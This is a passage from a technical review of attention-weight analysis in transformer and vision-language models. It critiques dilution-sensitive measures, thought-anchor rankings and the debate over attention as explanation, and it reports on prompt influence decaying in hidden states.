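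The improvement shows that attention to the system prompt can affect behaviour, but not that falling attention caused the drift. Strengthening an instruction might help just as much in a conversation where attention never fell. The results by round also make that explanation less convincing. Split-softmax boosts low attention shares most, so its advantage should be greatest late in a conversation, but it did better than repetition in the early rounds and worse in the later ones. A cleaner test would restore the share to its first-round level and check whether the drift disappears.

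The chatbot may also be picking up a different style from the conversation itself. By round eight, its context contains many messages written under its partner's instruction, which would explain why it starts to follow that instruction. This would mean higher attention scores for later tokens rather than lower scores for the system prompt.

### The "cognitive fatigue" index

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, turn falling attention into a warning signal. They use "cognitive fatigue" as an analogy for the way long outputs become repetitive or lose track of the task, and they compute an index of it as the model writes:

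fatigue = 0.40 × (1 − A) + 0.35 × E + 0.25 × D

A is attention to the prompt. E measures how far the entropy of the next-token probabilities lies outside a fixed normal range. D measures how far the model's hidden state has moved since the end of the prompt. Both E and D are scaled between 0 and 1.

The text describes A as the mean attention to the prompt, but the formula sums the last layer's weights on the first 64 prompt tokens, or on the whole prompt if it is shorter, and averages that sum over the heads. A is therefore a raw share of attention, and subtracting it from 1 does not correct for the length of the text or for the attention sink, which is usually among those 64 tokens.

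The index consequently rises even for a model whose attention is perfectly even throughout:

| Prompt tokens | Generated tokens | A | Attention's contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 120 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 192 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 192 | 120 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 1,446 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 1,446 | 120 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

Marwah and colleagues trigger an alert when the smoothed index reaches 0.50, so a long prompt can bring the index most of the way to that threshold before the model has written anything. They varied the amount of neutral filler around a question and found that attention to the prompt was near zero throughout at 1,446 tokens, which they call an early collapse, but much higher at 192. However, if attention were spread evenly, the 64 measured tokens would get 7.5 times as large a share in the shorter text from the first step.

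Marwah and colleagues list dilution among the causes of fatigue, which could be a reason to include it in the index. If a smaller share of attention weakens the prompt's influence, the raw share is the right measure. The index should then predict failures better with this component than without it, but the evidence for that is weak.

In a test on HotpotQA, the full index identified the most repetitive quarter of outputs with an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.954 for entropy alone, 0.929 for drift alone and 0.307 for attention alone, which is worse than guessing. If the attention-only test treated low attention as the warning sign, as the index does, the most repetitive outputs tended to attend to the prompt more than the others did.

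Marwah and colleagues still give attention the largest weight, because they consider it the signal most directly related to following instructions. Their experiments measure repetition, and they state that the index does not cover instruction drift that doesn't show up as repetition. They also capped outputs at 120 tokens, much shorter than the long texts that motivate the index.

### Attention to images during reasoning

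A vision-language model converts an image into tokens and places them in its context along with the question, so the total attention weight on the image is subject to dilution, just like the weight on a system prompt. Jung and colleagues designed SPARC to offset this decline. Two other groups measured the decline and tried to show that the model's attention also shifts away from the relevant part of the image.

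*v1* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied TVC-7B, a model trained to reason about images. The model had to write a caption that picked out one marked object in a photograph. In the three layers examined, the summed attention to the image fell steadily as the caption grew. The paper also divided the mean weight of the tokens in the marked region by the mean weight of all image tokens. This ratio started above 1 in two of the three layers, but by the middle of the caption it had settled at about 0.8.

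Dilution can't affect this ratio, because both means come from the same row. A value of 0.8 means that a token in the marked region received 20% less weight than the average image token. Chung and colleagues conclude that the model loses focus on what matters. But a caption such as "the man on the left" also requires attention to the other people, and the model may already have processed the marked object by then. A few attention sinks elsewhere in the image would also raise the overall mean and push the ratio below 1.

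In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) tracked attention in Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and GLM-4.6V-Flash as the models' reasoning grew longer. They used 300 questions each from MathVista (mathematical problems with diagrams), MMMU-Pro (expert-level questions) and HallusionBench (altered images meant to provoke hallucinations). Annotators drew boxes around everything in each image that was needed for the answer. The researchers then summed the attention to the image and to the boxes in the six layers of each model that best distinguished relevant from irrelevant regions.

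The studies' measures point in different directions:

| Study | Measure | Change as the text grows | Sensitive to dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Sum over the image | Steady fall | Yes |
| Chung and colleagues | Mean in the target region divided by mean in the image | Settles at about 0.8 | No |
| Raghu and Pandev | Sum over the image | Falls by 65% to 91% | Yes |
| Raghu and Pandev | Sum over the relevant region | Falls by 57% to 91% | Yes |
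| Raghu and Pandev | Relevant region's fraction of image attention | Rises in both Qwen models, mixed in GLM | No |

Raghu and Pandev argue that the fall in attention to the relevant region rules out harmless redistribution, in which a model attends less to the image but keeps its attention on the evidence. The total attention on the region can't establish this, because dilution reduces attention to every part of the input as the response grows. If attention is spread evenly, dilution alone produces a 65% fall when the response is only 1.8 times as long as the input, and a 91% fall when it is about ten times as long.

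The fraction of image attention that falls on the region is the better test, and it rose on average in both Qwen models on all three benchmarks. Raghu and Pandev call this pattern "less but smarter" and treat it as a secondary observation. The pattern conflicts with the result for TVC-7B, because for a fixed region the fraction and the ratio of means always move in the same direction. The models, tasks and layers all differ, so loss of focus may occur only in some settings.

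### Does length explain the link with errors?

A falling attention curve and a rising error rate will appear related if both depend on how much the model has written. Comparing correct and incorrect answers avoids this only if they are compared after the same number of tokens. Raghu and Pandev compared them at the same percentage of the reasoning. Longer responses were more often wrong, so the incorrect answers tended to contain more tokens at each percentage.

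Suppose a model attends evenly to all tokens, and its input has 1,000 image tokens and 100 others. The image receives 59% of the attention 60% of the way through a 1,000-token response, but 34% at the same relative point in a 3,000-token response. If the longer response is wrong, the model will seem to have neglected the image.

Response length can't affect attention at the first reasoning token. On HallusionBench, incorrect responses already had less image attention at that token, by 0.36 to 0.82 standard deviations depending on the model. This supports a real link between low image attention and errors on that benchmark, although differences in image size or question length could contribute. On MathVista, incorrect responses instead had more image attention at the first token.

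Raghu and Pandev also tested the length objection directly. They fitted a logistic regression to predict a response's correctness from its length and the area under its curve of image attention during the reasoning. They trained on one benchmark and tested on another, for 18 combinations of model, training set and test set, with ten data splits for each.

- The area and the length had a correlation of −0.43, so they overlap but are far from identical.
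- In 10 of the 18 combinations, image attention mattered more to the predictions than length did.
- In 148 of the 180 splits, more image attention predicted a correct answer when length was held constant.

Image attention still contributed, which it should not have done if it were just another measure of response length. But 10 of 18 is close to half, and the 180 splits reuse the same responses, so they are not independent tests.

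The control also removes only part of the length effect. Dilution depends on the number of image tokens and the length of the input, which the regression omits. A larger image would raise the measured attention even if the model used it no differently. The regression also assumes that response length has a linear effect, although dilution follows a curve. The test shows that image attention helps predict errors after controlling for response length, but not that attention to the image fell faster than it would from dilution alone.

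Low image attention is not even a consistent predictor of errors. The table shows error rates for confident (low-entropy) responses, with ranges covering the three models.

| Benchmark | Confident, more image attention | Confident, little image attention |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 0% to 6% | 20% to 40% |
| MathVista | 8% to 13% | 0% |

The groups with little image attention contained only 2 to 8 responses on average, so the percentages are rough. A regression on all responses gave a similar contrast, with a significant penalty on MMMU-Pro for two of the three models and none on MathVista. Raghu and Pandev then replaced the 5% of accepted answers with the least image attention. This raised the accuracy of the accepted answers in 6 of the 18 combinations and lowered it in 12.

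They argue that a model can often extract the numbers from a mathematical diagram once and then work from the text it has written. It doesn't need to attend to the diagram again, so we would expect attention to the diagram to fall during a correct solution.

### Text between an image and a question

In *Keep Images in Sight*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed up to 32,768 tokens of unrelated essays between an image and a question about it. They measured the image's share of attention at the last prompt token, averaged over all heads and layers. In a LLaVA model built on Llama 3.1-8B, this share fell from 11.08% without the essays to 1.51% with 32,768 tokens of them.

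The share fell by a factor of 7.3, but the ratio to uniform also depends on how much the total number of tokens grew. The number of image tokens is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. If the input without the essays has fewer than about 5,170 tokens, adding 32,768 tokens multiplies the total by more than 7.3, and the ratio to uniform rises.

Common LLaVA designs turn an image into 576 to 2,880 tokens, so the short input is probably well below this limit. The table assumes another 100 tokens for the question and the standard parts of the prompt.

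| Image tokens | Essay tokens | Share under even attention | Measured share | Ratio to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 0 | 85.2% | 11.08% | 0.13 |
| 576 | 32,768 | 1.7% | 1.51% | 0.88 |
| 2,880 | 0 | 96.6% | 11.08% | 0.11 |
| 2,880 | 32,768 | 8.1% | 1.51% | 0.19 |

The image's raw share of attention falls by a factor of seven, while its ratio to uniform rises by a factor of 1.6 or 6.7, depending on the size of the image. Both curves are correct. In the short input, the image makes up most of the tokens but gets little of the attention, probably because an attention sink takes much of the rest. The essays add thousands of tokens that receive even less attention on average than the image tokens do, which lowers the overall average and so raises the image's ratio to uniform.

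The rising ratio does not mean that the model uses the image more. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image's share of attention fell from 5.74% to 1.38%, but its ratio to uniform rises as long as the short input has fewer than about 10,400 tokens. The model's accuracy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in images, fell from 85.8% to 51.6%, close to guessing. The raw share gives the better warning here, because the normalised curve alone would not have revealed the problem.

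### Separating position from competition

Accuracy could fall because the essays compete with the image or because they move it further from the question. Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of distance by changing only the positions. The models they tested use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. They kept the short input but set the angles as if thousands of tokens lay between the image and the question.

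Accuracy fell even when no text was added. On TextVQA, where the model answers questions about writing in an image, a shift of 24,576 positions lowered the LLaVA model's accuracy by about six points. InternVL3-2B lost 8.5 points when the question moved later and 3.7 when the image moved earlier. These losses come from changes in the attention scores, since the number of competing tokens stayed the same.

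Xu and colleagues then did the reverse, which they call visual position re-anchoring. They kept all the essays but rotated the image's cached keys so that the image seemed as close to the question as in the short input. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had scored 79.6 on TextVQA without the essays and 37.6 with them. Re-anchoring raised the score with the essays to 71.6. The method improved 97 of 100 scores across ten models and ten benchmarks.

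This recovery shows that most of the loss in this example could be reversed without removing any text. Competition may still have contributed to the loss, because higher scores for the image can also offset a larger number of competitors. In the LLaVA model, re-anchoring gained 25.6 points, much more than the six points lost in the short input. Position and competition may therefore reinforce each other, though the two experiments used slightly different distances.

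Re-anchoring also raised attention to the image, but the size of the increase only weakly predicted which questions benefited. In the LLaVA model, the image's share of attention on TextVQA rose from 3.55% to 12.05%. The correlation across questions between the change in attention and the change in score was only 0.17, compared with 0.24 and 0.37 in two Qwen models.

### Taking the image away

If a model no longer uses an image, replacing it with a blank one should not change the model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues made this comparison on a task where the model had to find a detail in an image and report the matching code from a list in the surrounding text. With 32,768 tokens of text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 11.0% of the questions correctly with the image and 12.5% with a blank one, so it apparently got nothing useful from the image on this task. On ordinary TextVQA questions at the same length,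 about 4% of its attention went to the image and it scored 43.8, so a small share of attention does not by itself mean that a model isn't using the image.

Removing the image midway through the reasoning tests whether the rest of the reasoning depends on using it again. The researcher deletes the image after the model has written the first half of its solution, then lets the model finish. If accuracy barely changes, the later steps needed little further access to the image. This could be because the model had already written down everything it needed, or because it never uses the image again even when it should. Accuracy would also hold steady if the questions can be answered without the image, so the test needs a comparison in which the image is missing from the start.

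Chung and colleagues tested the opposite intervention by training their model, v1, to copy pieces of the image into its reasoning whenever it needed them, which adds new image tokens close to the current step. v1 averaged 50.6% on three sets of mathematical problems with diagrams, compared with 45.3% for Qwen2.5-VL, the model it was built from. With the copying switched off, v1 averaged 39.6%. The fall below the original model's score suggests that v1 had come to rely on the copies during training, so the 11-point difference overstates how much an ordinary model loses without them.

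## Ranking reasoning steps by the attention they receive

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and their later steps attend to earlier ones. Researchers have used this attention to look for the steps that shape the rest of the reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses it to rank whole sentences. The paper defines a thought anchor as a sentence with an outsized influence on what follows.

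They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 48 layers of 40 heads. They chose ten competition problems from the MATH dataset, each of which the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. These 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence.

### From tokens to sentences

The method turns token weights into one number per sentence in four steps:

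1. In each head, average the attention weights over all pairs of tokens between a later and an earlier sentence. For sentences of 30 and 20 tokens, this is an average of 600 weights.
2. For each sentence, average the results over all later sentences except the nearest four. This gives its column average.
3. Measure how sharply each head's column averages peak, and select the heads with the sharpest peaks. These are the receiver heads.
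4. Average each sentence's column averages over the receiver heads. This gives its receiver score.

Averaging in step 2 corrects for exposure, as it does for single tokens, but step 1 makes the score depend on sentence length. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that commas, full stops and line breaks attract high weights in many layers and heads. If a full stop gets a weight of 0.02 and the other tokens get zero, a 5-token sentence averages 0.004 and a 40-token sentence averages 0.0005.

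The measure of peakedness is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If one of 100 sentences gets more weight than the others and the others are tied, the kurtosis is 98. If five sentences share the higher weight, it is 18. The size of the gap does not affect these values, so a head that gives one sentence twice the weight of each of the others has the same kurtosis as a head that gives it 100 times the weight.

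Some heads were consistently more peaked than others. When Bogdan and colleagues split the problems into two halves, the heads' kurtosis values in one half correlated at 0.67 with those in the other. The 16 most peaked heads also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their column averages. But randomly chosen heads correlated at 0.45, so much of the agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

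### Which sentences score highest

GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function. Receiver scores were highest for sentences that state a plan, express doubt or go back on an earlier step ("Wait…"), or check a result. Sentences that carry out a calculation scored low. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the high-scoring sentences organise the reasoning, while calculations mostly carry out what earlier sentences already determined.

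The same three kinds of sentence scored highest in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where the researchers averaged over 64 heads instead of 16 because this made the differences more pronounced. Two other findings from the Qwen model did not hold in the Llama model. In the Qwen model, receiver heads were more common in later layers, and the top-scoring sentences received 1.8 times as much attention through these heads as they did in the base model, which had no reasoning training.

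The receiver heads seem to matter for solving problems. On 32 MATH problems, the Qwen model's accuracy was 64.1%. Disabling the 512 heads with the highest kurtosis reduced it to 27.7%, while disabling 512 control heads from the same layers reduced it to 37.3%. With 256 heads disabled, the gap between the two conditions was only 4 points. These results don't provide evidence about the sentences the heads attend to.

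### How position affects the score

One of the two ways Bogdan and colleagues describe in which a sentence's position influences its score is that later sentences compete with more sentences for attention. If two earlier sentences equally share all of a head's attention at sentence 20, each gets half, but if ten such sentences share it by sentence 100, each gets a tenth. Sentence 20 therefore has an advantage over sentence 100, because it receives some of its attention while few sentences are competing for it.

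Closeness has the opposite effect, favouring later sentences, because sentences tend to attend more to nearby text. In a trace of 120 sentences, the sentences that attend to sentence 100 are at most 20 sentences away, while those that attend to sentence 20 are up to 100 away. The average for sentence 20 therefore includes many small weights from distant sentences.

To see how these effects combine, suppose that all 120 sentences are equally long and equally important, and that each divides its attention among the earlier ones by a fixed rule. The table shows the average share of attention that sentences 20 and 100 receive from later sentences, excluding the nearest four.

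| Rule for dividing attention | Sentence 20 | Sentence 100 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 1.7% | 0.9% | Sentence 20, by a factor of 1.9 |
| In proportion to 1/√distance | 1.3% | 1.5% | Sentence 100, by a factor of 1.2 |
| In proportion to 1/distance | 0.7% | 1.8% | Sentence 100, by a factor of 2.4 |

The two effects cancel only for a rule somewhere between the first two rows, and different attention heads follow different rules. Leaving out the nearest four sentences helps little. If those four were included, sentence 100 would lead by a factor of 2.7 under the last rule.

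This could affect comparisons between kinds of sentences, because they occur at different points in a solution. Checks, for example, tend to come in the second half, so closeness may account for part of their high scores. Bogdan and colleagues report finding no sign in exploratory analyses that position invalidates their findings. However, they list it as a limitation, and their only correction is to leave out the four sentences. One possible further correction is to divide each score by the average score at the same position in many other solutions of similar length.

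### Agreement with resampling and suppression

*Thought Anchors* includes two other measures of a sentence's importance, both based on changing something and observing the effect.

Resampling changes the text. The model generates 100 continuations from just after the sentence and 100 from just before it, where it usually writes a different sentence. The researchers discard replacements that mean nearly the same as the original, then compare the final answers. They can also compare how often a particular later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears with and without the original.

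Suppression keeps the text but blocks all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head. The sentence's effect is measured by how much the model's predictions for each later token change. Suppression is meant to isolate direct effects, whereas resampling also captures effects that pass through other sentences.

The three measures agree only weakly. The table shows rank correlations averaged over the 20 solutions. The first two rows compare scores for single sentences, and the other rows compare the effects of one sentence on another.

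| Measures compared | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver score and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver score and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Suppression and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

Receiver scores and resampling were positively associated in 18 of the 20 solutions. But a correlation of 0.22 means a sentence's rank by attention accounts for only about 5% of the variation in its rank by resampling. Sentence position could also produce or hide some of the correlation if it affects both measures.

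We don't expect the measures to agree perfectly, because they capture different effects and 100 continuations give a noisy estimate. Suppression also puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adds that suppression measures changes in the predictions at a later sentence's position, not the effect on the sentence itself, and that it blocks only one sentence at a time. If two sentences state the same result, blocking either one may change little, even if the model needs one of them.

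Plans and expressions of doubt rank high by both attention and resampling. Checks have high receiver scores, but resampling them has a relatively small effect on the final answer. This would make sense if later sentences refer back to a check that only confirmed an earlier result.

In one solution, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first proposed 20, then converted the number to decimal and got the correct answer, 19. Sentence 13, which proposes the conversion, stood out under resampling because the chance of a correct answer rose sharply there. The sentences with high receiver scores begin a calculation or state a conclusion. Suppression linked the doubt in sentence 12 to the explanation of the error in sentence 66. Bogdan and colleagues present this as a case where the measures complement each other, and attention and suppression highlighted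 many of the same sentences.

The main advantage of receiver scores is that they can be computed from the attention weights without running the model again, whereas resampling requires generating hundreds of continuations per sentence.

### Averaging over a fixed window

Li and colleagues score single tokens instead of sentences, using a measure they call Future Attention Influence (FAI). They average the weights over a selected group of heads, for instance the 30% that attend to the most distant tokens. When they use FAI in training, they then average the weight each token receives between 10 and 100 tokens later:

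FAI(j) = [w(j + 10, j) + w(j + 11, j) + … + w(j + 100, j)] / 91

The window removes the effect of closeness because every token receives its weights from the same distances. The last 100 tokens are an exception because their windows are cut short, and the last ten have no score.

The number of competing sentences matters even more than before. In the 120-sentence example, if we count only the attention each sentence receives from the 5th to the 15th sentence after it, sentence 20 leads by a factor of 3.8 under even attention, up from 1.9, because we no longer count the later periods in which it has many competitors. With attention proportional to 1/distance, sentence 20 trailed before but now leads by a factor of 1.3. As with single tokens, multiplying by the number of visible tokens would fully correct this only under even attention.

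A window also misses any influence beyond its end. At an average of 29 tokens per sentence, a 100-token window covers between three and four sentences, roughly the range that *Thought Anchors* leaves out. The link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 would span almost 1,600 tokens at that length.

Li and colleagues used FAI to improve reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. They increased the training signal by half for the 40% of tokens with the highest FAI. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on five maths benchmarks for different windows, with responses of up to about 1,000 tokens.

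| Tokens after the scored token | Average score |
|---|---|
| No FAI | 37.1 |
| 0 to 100 | 34.8 |
| 10 to 50 | 37.8 |
| 10 to 100 | 38.2 |
| 10 to 200 | 37.5 |
| 10 to the end of the response | 37.4 |

Leaving out the nearest tokens made the largest difference. Ending the window at 100 tokens instead of at the end of the response gained only 0.8 points, but the responses were short, so this is little evidence about longer ones. Increasing the signal for random tokens gave 37.1, so the choice of tokens seems to matter. But FAI tends to be higher for early tokens, which share attention with fewer other tokens, and a comparison with random tokens cannot measure how much of the gain comes from this bias.

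When analysing reasoning, Li and colleagues averaged through to the end of the response instead of applying the 100-token limit. They report that high-scoring tokens become more common towards the final answer and suggest that the model is consolidating its earlier reasoning. The closeness effect would produce the same pattern, because tokens near the end receive attention only from nearby positions.

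They also tested whether high-scoring tokens influence the text that follows. On 70 school maths problems, they replaced a token with another likely candidate and let the model continue. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in content words between the new and original continuations averaged 0.534 when the replaced token was high-scoring and 0.631 when it was low-scoring. In one example, replacing "much" in "how much does he spend" with "long" led the model to answer a different question, while replacing "over" with "in" changed nothing else. The kind of word replaced may confound the comparison, since changing a question word alters the meaning more than swapping one preposition for another, regardless of attention.

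Peaks in FAI computed from receiver heads coincided with peaks from the long-distance heads 61% of the time, compared with 22% expected by chance. High-FAI tokens often hold intermediate results, but calculation sentences had low receiver scores in *Thought Anchors*. Both can be true if later steps attend to the result of a calculation but not to the rest of the sentence, because averaging over the whole sentence hides the peak. Li and colleagues treat FAI as a way to locate influential tokens, not as a complete causal account of the reasoning.

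### Do different models rank sentences alike?

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) reuse receiver scores to make a model's reasoning less useful for training a rival model while still letting users read it. They do this by deleting some of its thought anchors. Before computing kurtosis, they subtract the average over all heads from each head's column averages. This stops position effects shared by all heads from influencing the choice of receiver heads, but those effects remain in the sentence scores.

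One study ranked reasoning steps by the attention they receive in a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and a student model, Llama-3.2-3B. It compared the teacher's rankings with the student's before and after training the student on the teacher's reasoning. Both models read the same 128 texts.

| | MATH, before | MATH, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation over all sentences | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
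| Overlap of the top five sentences | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's thought anchors, but most of the agreement was there before the student had seen any of the teacher's reasoning. Position and punctuation, which are the same for both models, could explain much of it. The overlap is the number of sentences in both top fives divided by the number in either, so 0.33 corresponds to about two and a half shared sentences and 0.41 to about three.

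Calculations were the most common kind of sentence among the top ten anchors of Hartman and colleagues. This seems to contradict *Thought Anchors*, but calculations are also the most common kind of sentence overall, at 33% in the data of Bogdan and colleagues. Hartman and colleagues also labelled sentences by keyword and counted every sentence without a match as a calculation.

Deleting anchors generally lowered the accuracy of students trained on maths reasoning, but not on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The method deletes expressions of doubt first, then plans, then checks, and uses receiver scores only to choose among sentences of the same kind. The lower accuracy may therefore come from losing these kinds of sentences, whether or not they received much attention.

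## Tests of whether attention tracks influence

A token influences an output if the output would have been different without it. An attention weight doesn't measure this, because the model may hardly depend on what one head attends to. Researchers have to change something in the model or its input and observe the effect to find out whether attention weights correlate with influence.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

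The best-known early tests used text classifiers built on recurrent networks. These networks read a text word by word, usually in both directions, and produce a vector for each word that also contains information about the surrounding words. An attention layer then averages these vectors with softmax weights, and the classifier predicts a label from the average. Many papers presented the words with large weights as the reason for the label.

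Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested two claims that should hold if attention weights explain a prediction. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving the attention to other words should change the prediction.

The first test compared the weights with gradients, which measure how much the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly, and with the effect of deleting each word. The rank correlation between weights and gradients averaged 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on classifying newsgroup posts by topic. In simpler models that compute each word's vector from that word alone, it was about 0.65 on both tasks.

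In the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the trained model's attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", and shuffling them changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while keeping the output within 0.01 of the original, and for the same review they found a set that highlighted "was". They often found such alternatives in other texts too, though not for patients whose records showed diabetes, probably because a few words determine the prediction in those cases.

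In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set one item's attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. Zeroing the highest weight usually had a larger effect than zeroing a random one. But in their main models, which attend to sentences in the final layer, the predicted class stayed the same in both cases for 84% to 90% of the texts.

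The next test removed items in order of importance, highest first, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model whose word vectors included context, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without context, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

### The reply

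Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained model would produce them. An average film review has 179 tokens, so the search for new weights could adjust about 179 numbers to reproduce a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention can be one valid explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

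"Attention is not not Explanation" first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all, by training versions that gave every word equal weight. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news task. Shuffling the attention weights of a news classifier therefore shows little, because the task doesn't require the model to choose between words.

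Another of their tests measures whether the weights contain useful information. They trained a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation and combines the words using weights from another model. For comparison, they also used weights from a full recurrent model that they had trained to imitate the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. The table shows the simple classifier's F1 scores.

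| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than the alternative ones on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, the anaemia task, the alternative weights did just as well.

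The two sides of the debate largely measured different properties. Jain and Wallace showed that more than one set of attention weights can usually produce the same prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained weights can identify useful words. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a 2022 paper concluded that whether attention tracks influence depends heavily on the task.

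### What carries over to models that generate text

In both 2019 studies, attention was a better guide to influence when each vector stood for one word. Mixed vectors are the problem from those studies that most clearly applies to transformers, because each vector in the later layers already combines information from many tokens.

The results on shuffled weights apply less well to large language models. A model with 1,024 heads can compensate for a change in one of them, and changing all of them at once disturbs every later layer. None of the three papers tested such a model. Serrano and Smith also warn that their measure is too coarse for language modelling, where almost any change might alter the most probable word. Changes in the probability of the next token are a better measure.

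Dividing each attention weight in a row by the uniform weight doesn't change the order of the tokens, so if the raw weights rank a step's tokens poorly by influence, the normalised weights do too.

*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) reports a removal test on nine language models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. At every step, each head kept only its N highest weights and set the rest to zero. Fairly small values of N kept the models' predictions close to normal, whereas keeping N random tokens disrupted them much more. So, at least on average, the weights identify tokens that the heads need. Multiplying the weights by the length of the value vectors made little difference for most models.

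Some of the damage came from the size of the output rather than missing tokens. When the researchers rescaled the retained weights to sum to 1, the models often needed far fewer tokens. A removal test without rescaling can therefore exaggerate the importance of the removed tokens.

Mudarisov and colleagues also kept one supporting fact fixed and added up to about 4,000 tokens of background text. The fact's tokens lost attention, as expected from dilution, but they also dropped in the ranking. Dilution can't change the order of existing weights, so some of the added tokens must have had higher scores than the fact's tokens.

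This kind of test shows which tokens a head needs to attend to directly. It doesn't show where their information came from.

### How long a prompt stays in the hidden states

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, avoids attention weights as a measure of influence and tracks the prompt's effect on the model's hidden states. The experiment works as follows:

1. Take two prompts that differ in one word, such as "raining" and "snowing", or in their wording, language or whole content.
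2. Place the same human-written text after both.
3. Subtract the hidden states of one run from those of the other at each position in the shared text.

The result is the prompt offset. Because both runs read the same text after the prompt, any difference must come from the prompt. If the model generated its own continuation of each prompt, the offset would also include the effect of the two different continuations.

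Xiang averaged the offset over eight continuations per pair, so that only the part common to all of them remained, and measured it at distances of up to 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. It fell roughly as a power of the distance:

offset ∝ i^(−α)

Here i is the number of tokens since the end of the prompt. With α = 1, a tenfold increase in i cuts the offset to a tenth, which is also how a prompt's share of attention falls in a long text when attention is spread evenly. With α = 0.6, the same increase cuts the offset to a quarter. The table shows the exponents, averaged over four kinds of prompt difference, for Qwen2.5 and for Pythia, a family of open models released with checkpoints from training.

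| Model | First layer, untrained | First layer, trained | Last layer measured, untrained | Last layer measured, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 0.95 | – | 0.55 |

In the deeper layers of trained models, α was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7, so the prompt's effect faded faster than in a network with random parameters.

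The size of the difference between the prompts hardly affected the rate. In the last measured layer of the trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.69 for a change of one word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. When Xiang shuffled the sentences in the text after the prompt, α in the last measured layer of the trained Pythia-1b fell by about 0.1. The number of tokens was unchanged, so length alone can't account for the rate in trained models. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives the model relevant recent content to attend to, but did not test this.

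Xiang also proves an upper limit for models with bounded attention scores. For a prompt of P tokens and a model of L layers, the offset after i tokens is at most:

C × P × (L + ln i)^(L−1) / i

The constant C depends on the model. The offset must therefore eventually fall almost as fast as 1/i. But the limit only becomes informative when i is much larger than P times e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between a row's highest and lowest scores. In the early layers of the trained Pythia-160m, the median gap was 17 to 18, so a 26-token prompt would need to be followed by hundreds of millions of tokens before the limit became informative. The proof therefore can't be used to predict or rule out exponents measured over 1,000 or 2,000 tokens.

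### Direct reading and relay

A later token can get information about the prompt in two ways. It can attend to the prompt directly, or it can attend to an intermediate token that has already absorbed information from the prompt. Xiang calls the second path relay. Each attention layer's contribution to the offset splits exactly into these parts:

offset added = difference in what the prompt tokens contribute + difference in what the later tokens contribute

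In the first layer, the tokens after the prompt can't relay information from it, because their input vectors are identical in both runs. From the second layer on, their input vectors contain information from the prompt.

A simplified model, adapted from one that Xiang solves exactly, shows why relay lasts longer. In this model, attention is even and each layer adds the average offset of all visible tokens. The two prompts have 100 tokens each and differ by 1 at every position.

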